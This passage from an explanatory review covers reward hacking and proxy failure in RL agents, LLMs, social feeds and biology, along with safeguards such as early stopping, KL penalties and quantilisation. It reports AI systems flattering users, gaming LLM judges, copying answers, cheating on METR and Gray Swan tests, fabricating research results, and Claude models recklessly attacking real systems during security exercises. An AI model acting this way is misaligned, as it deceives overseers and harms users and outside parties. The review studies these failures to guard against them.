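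Any fixed penalty for checking would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check for the recounting paperclip machine. But these agents needed a penalty large enough to change what they learned. Metoyer tested no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear how large the penalty must be.

### Predictions that failed

Some agents found another way to waste time even without the reset. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, each time satisfying the need to pick things up. Metoyer calls this farming. With normalisation on, none of 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming was a poor strategy because the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. The agents that farmed at the fastest growth rate, 1/20, ended with a homeostatic reward of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

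When Metoyer replaced the homeostatic reward with a fixed bonus for every pick-up, farming did increase an agent's reward. All 20 agents farmed, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and collecting a total bonus of about 77. The limit on the homeostatic reward therefore removed the incentive to farm, but did not always stop agents from farming.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14 and did not support these nine:

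| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula based on need growth, discounting and bonus size predicts how often agents farm | Only the comparison that changed need growth alone came out as predicted |
| Agents that earn each bonus only once do not farm | The measure labelled all 10 as farmers, apparently by mistake: they were prolonging episodes |
| Farming takes hold before the agent first finds the goal | Starting agents near the goal made no difference: 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 |
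| Larger bonuses cause more farming, and normalisation removes this effect | Without normalisation, no agents farmed at any bonus size |
| Needs that grow back make agents learn faster | They did not |
| Normalisation makes agents more likely to press the reset repeatedly | All agents with the reset pressed it repeatedly, with or without normalisation |
| At a cost of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail the task | All 20 solved it |
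| Agents also farm in the second task | Some did early in training, but none of 80 runs ended that way |
| Many agents that find the goal and later fail have partly learned the task first | Only 7 of 77 had |

The last result changed Metoyer's account of the main finding. Most agents had reached the goal by chance and never learned to reach it reliably, so the reset had kept them from learning a skill rather than destroying one they already had.

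The difference between 2 of 80 and 71 of 80 is far too large to be luck, but it comes from small tasks and a single learning algorithm. Apart from normalisation, Metoyer kept nearly all of the algorithm's settings fixed, including the one that controls how strongly training encourages varied behaviour. That setting matters because the agents that failed were still acting almost at random. The reset was also always available, but the reward channel in a real system may not be.

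### Telling a bad goal from a bad learner

A failure comes from the goal if the bad behaviour earns the most reward, as it did for the language model that earned full reward by answering 1 to every question. One way to check is to look for a better-behaved policy that would have earned more under the same reward function.

Such a policy existed in both of these experiments. In the two-variable task, a model could add whatever was missing when a variable was low and nothing when it was high. GPT-4o mini did roughly this for A, and doing the same for B would have avoided ever-larger penalties. In Metoyer's main task, with the slower growth rate and normalisation on, agents trained without the reset reached the goal in about 20 steps and received a total reward of roughly 1.5 or more. Agents with the reset could have done the same, for the same reward, by never pressing it. Metoyer's calculation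 of the best solutions assumes an agent that can see the whole layout, but this comparison doesn't need that assumption because both groups had the same limited view.

Neither experiment found over-optimisation, because the systems that failed also scored poorly on the reward they were given. GPT-4o mini's rewards got worse as B increased, and Metoyer's agents earned less than half the reward they could have. Both language models sometimes showed something like runaway pursuit, while Metoyer's agents settled into a routine that kept their needs low and usually left the door shut.

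A system trained or instructed with a limited goal may not stop at the limit, just as an unlimited reward need not give a system an unlimited goal. Lowering the ceiling further would not have helped Metoyer's agents, because solving the task already gave more reward than anything else. Penalising the reset did help, but a designer can only do that if they know which action gives the agent control over its own reward.

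## Observations of AI products, institutions and living things

In the experiments described so far, researchers built small environments and could work out what good behaviour in them would be. That is much harder with products, institutions and animals. Observers can often show that a system exploited a proxy, and sometimes that people were worse off. But several things usually change at once, with no unaffected case for comparison, so it is hard to tell what caused the failure or how far it would have gone without intervention.

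### A chatbot that pleased its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

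OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial individually, and a small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, then

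honest answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on user feedback, exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Two changes that each move 25% of the weight to user feedback are harmless separately, but together they make the flattering answer score higher.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they had the same weakness as the new reward signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well both in training and in the trial meant to check that training.

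The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is good evidence that a model can score well on users' approval while, in its developer's judgement, serving them worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's account gives no results for a version trained without the new signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its later one, it blamed a combination of changes and called this an early assessment. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, so the episode did not test whether the flattery would have kept growing.

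In another case, a flaw in a reward carried over from one model to the next. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of their output to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning the creatures excessively. A loop like this can continue after any single training run ends. OpenAI published an explanation in April 2026, and the harm seems to have been slight.

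### Rewriting a prompt to satisfy a judge

The prompt revision that raised an automatic judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in precision, also happened in a working system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running programs that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of AI agents, most of which reviewed contracts and legal documents. A version stayed in use if it scored at least as well as the last one.

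The judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer, and the revision made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of terms that the judge scored highly. The rewriting program had no information about which terms those were, and found the passage by trying revisions and keeping the ones that scored well.

The size of the jump is less certain than the two percentages suggest. Most of the suites on which Wahi tested the agents were small, and none of the listed suites has a number of cases that could produce both figures. With fewer than 20 cases, 23.1% has to be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% has to be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates therefore seem to come from different sets of cases, unless Wahi pooled several suites or runs.

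Another incident did make an agent worse. Because of a bug, the software that prepared the test labels had marked an agreement as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error. To raise the score, the rewriting program deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The proxy score rose while the agent's true ability fell, as in over-optimisation, although Wahi gives no figures for the decline.

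Wahi also reports that the program once improved a judge's score by replacing its entire marking guide, which told it to rate software from 1 to 5, with a placeholder. The scoring software could then no longer read the judge's answers, and it recorded a 3 whenever it could not find a rating. Human ratings tended to be closer to 3 than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the empty guide as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

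In early tests on 47 contract cases, agents that could open stored files found the expected answers there and copied them, scoring 100%. Without the files or any tools, the same agents scored 68.1%. Losing the tools could explain part of that difference, but the records show agents copying the answers.

The causes are clearer in these cases than in the ChatGPT episode, because Wahi could inspect each revision and trace its effect on the score. The cases provide little evidence about whether optimisers pursue proxy goals without limit, since a typical run had only about five rounds of rewriting.

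### Models that cheat on tests

METR, which tests AI models before and after release, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that leading models were exploiting flaws in its tests. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (about 0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

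Asking the model to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended did not solve the problem of reward hacking. In figures that MIRI reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with that instruction. The increase may be due to chance.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's measurements nearly useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

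METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if every cheating attempt counted as a failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as a success. METR does not consider the test reliable at the higher end.

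In its own report on GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour and much of it was fairly obvious. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than its predecessor to say it knew it was being tested. The model may be less aware of tests, or it may just not mention them.

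By December 2026, the newest models did much better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which ran models through 25 scenarios. These are some of the rates of reward hacking that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives:

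| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models available cheated least, so reward hacking does not simply increase with ability. The table can't show how much OpenAI's models improved after June, because METR and Gray Swan used different tests. METR cautions that a test's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so each rate describes a model in a particular setting.

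These tests show models exploiting a proxy. A model that cheats leaves its user without a real solution, but the tests do not measure how true performance changes as optimisation pressure grows. Even persistent cheating stops when the model submits its answer or runs out of time.

### Reckless pursuit of a limited task

An agent can also do serious damage while pursuing a goal with a clear end. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find one piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

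Anthropic identified two problems. One was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Researchers studied both by rerunning the models from points within the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence.

| Model | How it treated the evidence | What happened in the reruns |
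|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not | Stronger hints barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised that it was wrong | Usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Attacked significantly less often after clues that nobody had authorised it |

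Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it withdrew that conclusion after these tests. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic has investigated the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

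The incidents resemble the argument about the paperclip machine with a limited target. A system can finish the task of finding one secret, but this doesn't limit the means it uses. Anthropic had never before tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its bounds. A model could respect those bounds only by giving up, and not every model was able to do so. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

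The models still pursued a narrow goal. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide evidence. It also searched about 481 million records of other model activity and found no further incident of similar severity. This suggests that such behaviour is rare, but probably few of those records involved a comparable situation.

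The assessment does not show that training on a proxy made the models reckless, and Anthropic found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but this did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. When researchers simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so they could behave differently on real systems.

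### Feeds that never finish

Unlike a security exercise, a social media feed runs indefinitely. Its ranking program predicts how each user will react to each post, shows the posts with the highest scores, and makes new predictions the next time the user opens the app. The proxy is engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and similar reactions.

Code that Twitter, now called X, published in spring 2023 shows how such a score works. The code multiplied the probability of each reaction by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report for breaking the rules −369. Suppose a friendly post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It scores 0.05 + 0.135, or about 0.19. A provocative post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.56, but a 0.1% chance that the user reports it lowers its score to about 0.19. A designer can therefore penalise posts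 that users object to strongly enough to report, but this does nothing about hostile posts that they enjoy arguing with.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 and published the results as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each of 806 users, they compared the posts the algorithm had placed at the top of the feed with the newest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the user about both. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users reported that the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.

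Each person judged both sets of posts, so differences between users can't explain these results. The audit also measured users' preferences, which are closer to the true objective than engagement is. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall but not its political posts, so ranking by engagement seems to have served them modestly well in general but failed them on politics. Stated preferences are also a proxy. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by them would have reduced anger and hostility, but might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

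The audit compares ranking by engagement with no such ranking, so it can't show how the effects change as optimisation gets stronger. It also measures only immediate reactions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithms were evidently good at holding attention, but their political polarisation did not change detectably. Any lasting political harm from the algorithms was either too small for the experiment to detect or took longer than three months to develop.

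Feeds come closer to endless optimisation than the other products here, because nothing in the ranking program's score indicates that a user has seen enough. The limits come from outside the score. People have to sleep and work, rival apps compete for their time, and the company can change the weights.

### One account for schools, brains and peacocks

Proxies also cause trouble outside computing. Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (Behavioral and Brain Sciences, 2024) that many such cases have the same structure. A regulator has a goal it can't pursue directly, so it rewards or selects agents by a proxy. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be people or have intentions.

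| | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | Education authority | Teachers | Test scores | Good education |
| Brain | System that assigns value to actions | Competing plans and habits | Dopamine signals | Survival and health |
| Peafowl | Peahens choosing mates | Peacocks | Showy tails | Healthy offspring |

John and colleagues hold that whenever a regulator rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. Teachers who teach to the test get higher scores than equally good teachers who don't, so the practice spreads and the scores become a worse measure of education. This can happen without deceit if schools copy whichever school has the best scores.

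The account describes this as a tendency in which the proxy often fails only partly. It is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting any one of them, because the pressure can be strong or weak and other forces may oppose it. Three kinds of opposing force help explain why peacocks' tails and school exams don't take over everything.

### When the display becomes too expensive

A longer tail may attract more mates, but it also makes a peacock easier to catch. Suppose the number of mates a surviving male attracts is proportional to his tail length L, in metres, and his chance of surviving to breed is 1 − L/2. His expected number of mates is then proportional to

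L × (1 − L/2).

This is largest at 1 metre, so selection stops lengthening tails there, even though females would always prefer a longer one. At that length, half of the males die before breeding. If females are choosier, and the number of mates is proportional to the square of tail length, the best length is about 1.33 metres and two thirds of the males die. Longer tails reduce survival, so the escalation must end, but the end point depends on the strength of the preference and can be bad for the males.

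Real peacocks may not fit this story. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues followed a free-ranging population in Japan for seven years and found no sign that females favour showier males (*Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains*, 2008). Other studies did find a preference. Nobody watched the tail evolve, so biologists have to infer from living birds both the pressure that lengthened it and the disadvantage that stopped it from getting longer.

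### Selection at a higher level

A group whose members exploit a proxy may lose out to other groups. A company that rewards staff for the number of calls they answer may find that they hang up on difficult customers. If those customers go to a competitor, the company has to change its measure or shrink. A public agency with no competitor can keep a bad measure for much longer. Competition can also fail because profit is itself a proxy, so a practice that harms customers without driving them away can spread through a whole industry.

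When several hens share a cage, one can lay well partly by bullying the others, so breeding from the best individual layers may also select for aggression. In an experiment reported in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), William Muir kept related hens together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and the number of eggs per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237. A group's egg count is still a proxy for what a farmer wants, but killing cage-mates no longer helps a hen's family get selected.

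### Needs that compete

A hungry animal stops eating when thirst or danger becomes more urgent. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that this competition between goals is the brain's main defence against proxy failure. Separate circuits drive feeding, drinking and mating, and another brain region, the striatum, acts as a "parliament" that selects between goals. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but together they track it better than any single goal pursued to excess. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal.

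A simple model shows how that could become endless. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If V is the expected value of an action and r is the reward, then

prediction error = r − V

and V rises by a fraction of this error each time. For food worth 10, V climbs towards 10 and the error disappears. David Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that addictive drugs produce some dopamine directly, so that the error never falls below a positive amount D. If D is 1 and the animal learns a tenth of each error, the drug's value rises by at least 0.1 with every dose, forever.

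If a drug always made the brain register more reward than it expected, the value the brain placed on the drug would grow without limit, which would be runaway pursuit in a living brain. Researchers can test this idea in rats. Once a rat has learned that a light signals food, it learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no surprise. If the reward is a drug that always exceeds expectation, the rat should learn about the tone anyway. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus* (2007), and the first signal blocked learning about the second, much as it does with food. This result is evidence against a value that grows without limit, but not against the broader idea that drugs distort learning.

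In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and sweetened water, and 94% preferred the water. The result suggests that how far an animal pursues a drug depends on what else is available, although laboratory rats are a poor guide to people with a long addiction.

### Is maximisation the right description?

Pier Luigi Sacco doubts that living things maximise anything as simple as pleasure. In another commentary, *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) starts from allostasis, the process by which the body anticipates its needs and keeps adjusting its targets to balance them. Unlike a thermostat, which has one fixed setpoint, the body raises its blood pressure before exertion and lowers it for sleep. Sacco argues that this conflicts with the economist's picture of a person who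 maximises utility, and that policies based on that picture will keep producing proxy failures. For example, a market for highly addictive products can appear to serve consumers because people choose to buy them.

Sacco accepts most of John and colleagues' account, including the parallel with drugs. But while John and colleagues see any imperfect proxy under pressure as a risk, Sacco puts more weight on a mismatch between a reward system that evolved when resources were scarce and an economy that can stimulate it endlessly. If Sacco is right, a proxy may work well for millions of years and fail only when the environment changes, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure.

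But the contrast with maximisation goes too far. In economics, utility need not mean pleasure, and a utility function can value balance highly and excess not at all, much as Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward does. Sacco's evidence counts only against maximising one quantity that can grow forever.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also accept that proxies fail, but their remedy is variety, both within one mind and across a population. They imagine programs that compete at rock-paper-scissors. If nearly all of them play rock, a program that plays paper takes over, then one that plays scissors, then rock again. The population keeps cycling without improving. In a more varied population, no single trick works against every opponent, so programs have to find better strategies.

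Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' examples range from genes to human societies, but most show that variety helps solve problems in general, not that it stops the pursuit of a proxy. Several goals can also fail to restrain each other. The language models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests mostly kept a single variable near its target, and the runaway behaviour appeared when they had to manage two. In a brain, other needs restrain the pursuit of a drug only if they can still override it, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe addiction as one goal repeatedly overriding the others.

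## Safeguards that limit how much is optimised

One way to limit the harm from pursuing a proxy goal is to optimise it less. Developers can end training early, keep a system's behaviour close to where it started, have it choose at random among good options instead of taking the best, or train it to look only one step ahead. These methods leave the proxy unchanged and give up some proxy score, and often some true value, to limit how badly things can go.

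### Stopping at a bend in the path

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop training if the designer knows only roughly how wrong the proxy is. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. They treat each reward function as a direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random.

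Training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy reward's own direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it turns and follows the face. The proxy reward keeps rising, though more slowly, but the true reward may start to fall. The path turns again at each new face, so over-optimisation becomes more likely as training continues.

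Suppose the policies lie on a flat map. The proxy reward rises fastest to the north, and the true reward rises fastest 40° west of north. Each unit travelled north adds cos 40°, or about 0.77, to the true reward. If the path then hits a wall and turns 60° to the east, it heads 100° away from the true reward's direction, and each unit travelled subtracts about 0.17 from the true reward.

A designer does not know which way the true reward points, but may be confident that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, the true reward could point as much as φ + θ away from the path. It can fall only if that total exceeds 90°, which happens when

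cos φ < sin θ.

The designer can measure the left side, which is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance as a share of the most that any direction could give. In the example, cos 60° is 0.5, which is below the threshold of sin 40°, or 0.64, so training should stop at the wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this share never increases along the steepest path, so once it drops below the threshold it stays there. Stopping as soon as it drops below the threshold gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

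The rule would also have ended training if the wall had turned the path 60° to the west. The path would then have been 20° from the true reward's direction, and each further unit along it would have added 0.94 to the true reward. The designer gives up that gain because they cannot tell the two cases apart from the proxy reward alone.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on about 30,000 combinations of small simulated environments and proxies, which they made by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it was expensive. These are the losses for one of the two training methods they used, and the other gave similar figures:

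| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff to avoid | 44% | 42% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 37% |
| Plain grid | 31% | 22% |
| Branching tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random connections between situations | 10% | 0.1% |

In some runs, stopping early increased the true reward. But in four fifths of all cases, full optimisation would not have reduced the true reward, and the stopping rule often ended those early too.

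The researchers could calculate the angle θ because they had chosen the true reward. A designer would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge samples of behaviour. Overestimating the angle only ends training sooner, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. The method also requires knowing how often a system takes each action in each situation, and for a language model the situations would include every possible partial text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest gathering better information about the true reward at the stopping point, so that training can continue with a more accurate proxy.

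### Stopping when somebody notices

Neth proposes a rule called "chill optimization", in which the designer builds the best available proxy, optimises it, stops if things start getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer doesn't need an angle, and needs to know only whether true value is going up or down, not by how much. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

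The rule does not guarantee any improvement, since true value may fall from the first step. It also works only if someone can detect the decline. In the three-output example, true value falls from 0.844 at four draws to 0.824 at eight. If each user only reports whether an answer was acceptable, a developer would need about 2,900 reports at each setting before that difference reached two standard errors, and with only a hundred would probably keep optimising.

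Neth adds that the effects of optimisation may appear late and may be hard to separate from those of other causes. A school's results could get worse because of a new exam policy or a flu epidemic. Stopping an AI system also requires being able to switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding an ideal proxy, but that designers cannot take it for granted.

### What a KL penalty allows

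Developers of language models often use a KL penalty as a restraint during training. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β).

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as updating a belief, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are desirable. They show that without the penalty, maximising the reward makes the model's varied output collapse into a degenerate distribution.

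Gans's text generator, whose proxy slightly overrates the worst output, C, shows how much depends on β.

| β | A | B | C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.001 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% | 0.400 |

A well-chosen penalty does better here than the best result from best-of-n sampling (0.844). But the proxy score rises all the way down the table, so you can't tell from it that a penalty of 0.03 is better than one of 0.001.

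A penalty reduces the reward as the new policy diverges from the original, whereas a budget caps the divergence. Both rule out anything the original policy would never do, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. But rare behaviour can still become common. With a budget of 10 nats, training could make a one-in-a-million behaviour happen 76% of the time, and a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 could become certain. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards have heavy tails, even a tiny divergence can allow an enormous reward with almost no gain in true value.

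### When the starting point is an imitation

Ideally, a developer would keep a system's behaviour close to that of people who can be trusted. In practice, the starting point is a model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system that stays close to this model may still behave unlike those people.

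Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a 1% probability because there was too little training data to rule it out. By the usual measure of imitation error, this mistake adds only 0.01 nats. A system that copies the model exactly uses none of its KL budget, but its KL divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation that fits the data, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Data from before the event can't count against this altered explanation, so the imitator gives it less weight only because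 its program is longer. If the addition takes 100 bits, the weight falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

When the event happens, a system trained for reward can switch to the altered explanation's behaviour. The switch uses at most about 69 nats (100 bits), and only once, so the average over the next 10,000 actions is less than 0.01 nats per action. This is true however cautious the trusted people are.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes a longer program to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this program grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

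They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, in which one copy played a student and another learned to play a teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student did the same. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it shifted towards the same behaviour with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

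Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies, after which silence had become the likely continuation. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones, even though the budget per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. They also doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,000 real lessons, which suggests that the 10-nat teacher had moved much further from people than from Mixtral.

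This supports the claim that a small budget can be enough to switch a model into simple, unhelpful behaviour. It does not confirm the whole theory, because the ideal imitator cannot run on any computer, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible explanations assigns. If three explanations put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%, and a system with a finite KL budget cannot take that action. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, a system that stays within a given KL budget of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the trusted people.

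People must be available to answer the system's requests, although these become rare over time. The system may also never discover good strategies that people would not have tried. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so the proposal is untested.

### Choosing at random from the top

A quantiliser limits the probability of each option directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer starts with a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D.

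Narrowing the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of taking action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times what the base distribution would cause. The designer can set this limit without knowing which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy.

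Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The plans' proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they are accurate except that the top plan's score leaves out 5 units of harm.

| q | Plans left | Average proxy score | Expected harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
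| 0.001 (maximisation) | 1 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 captures most of the possible gain. Each further tenfold cut in q can hardly raise the proxy score, but still increases the expected harm tenfold.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, because an option cannot win more than n times as often as it appears in a single draw. Limiting the number of draws therefore also limits harm. KL budgets are looser because they restrict only an average. A quantiliser with q set to 1 in 22,000 can diverge from its base by at most 10 nats, and it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 2.2%. A 10-nat KL budget would allow that probability to reach 76%.

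The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people already cause serious harm one time in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 might cause it one time in a hundred. *When to use quantilization* argues that the base is fairly safe because teachers may forget to list some failures in a reward function, but should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves.

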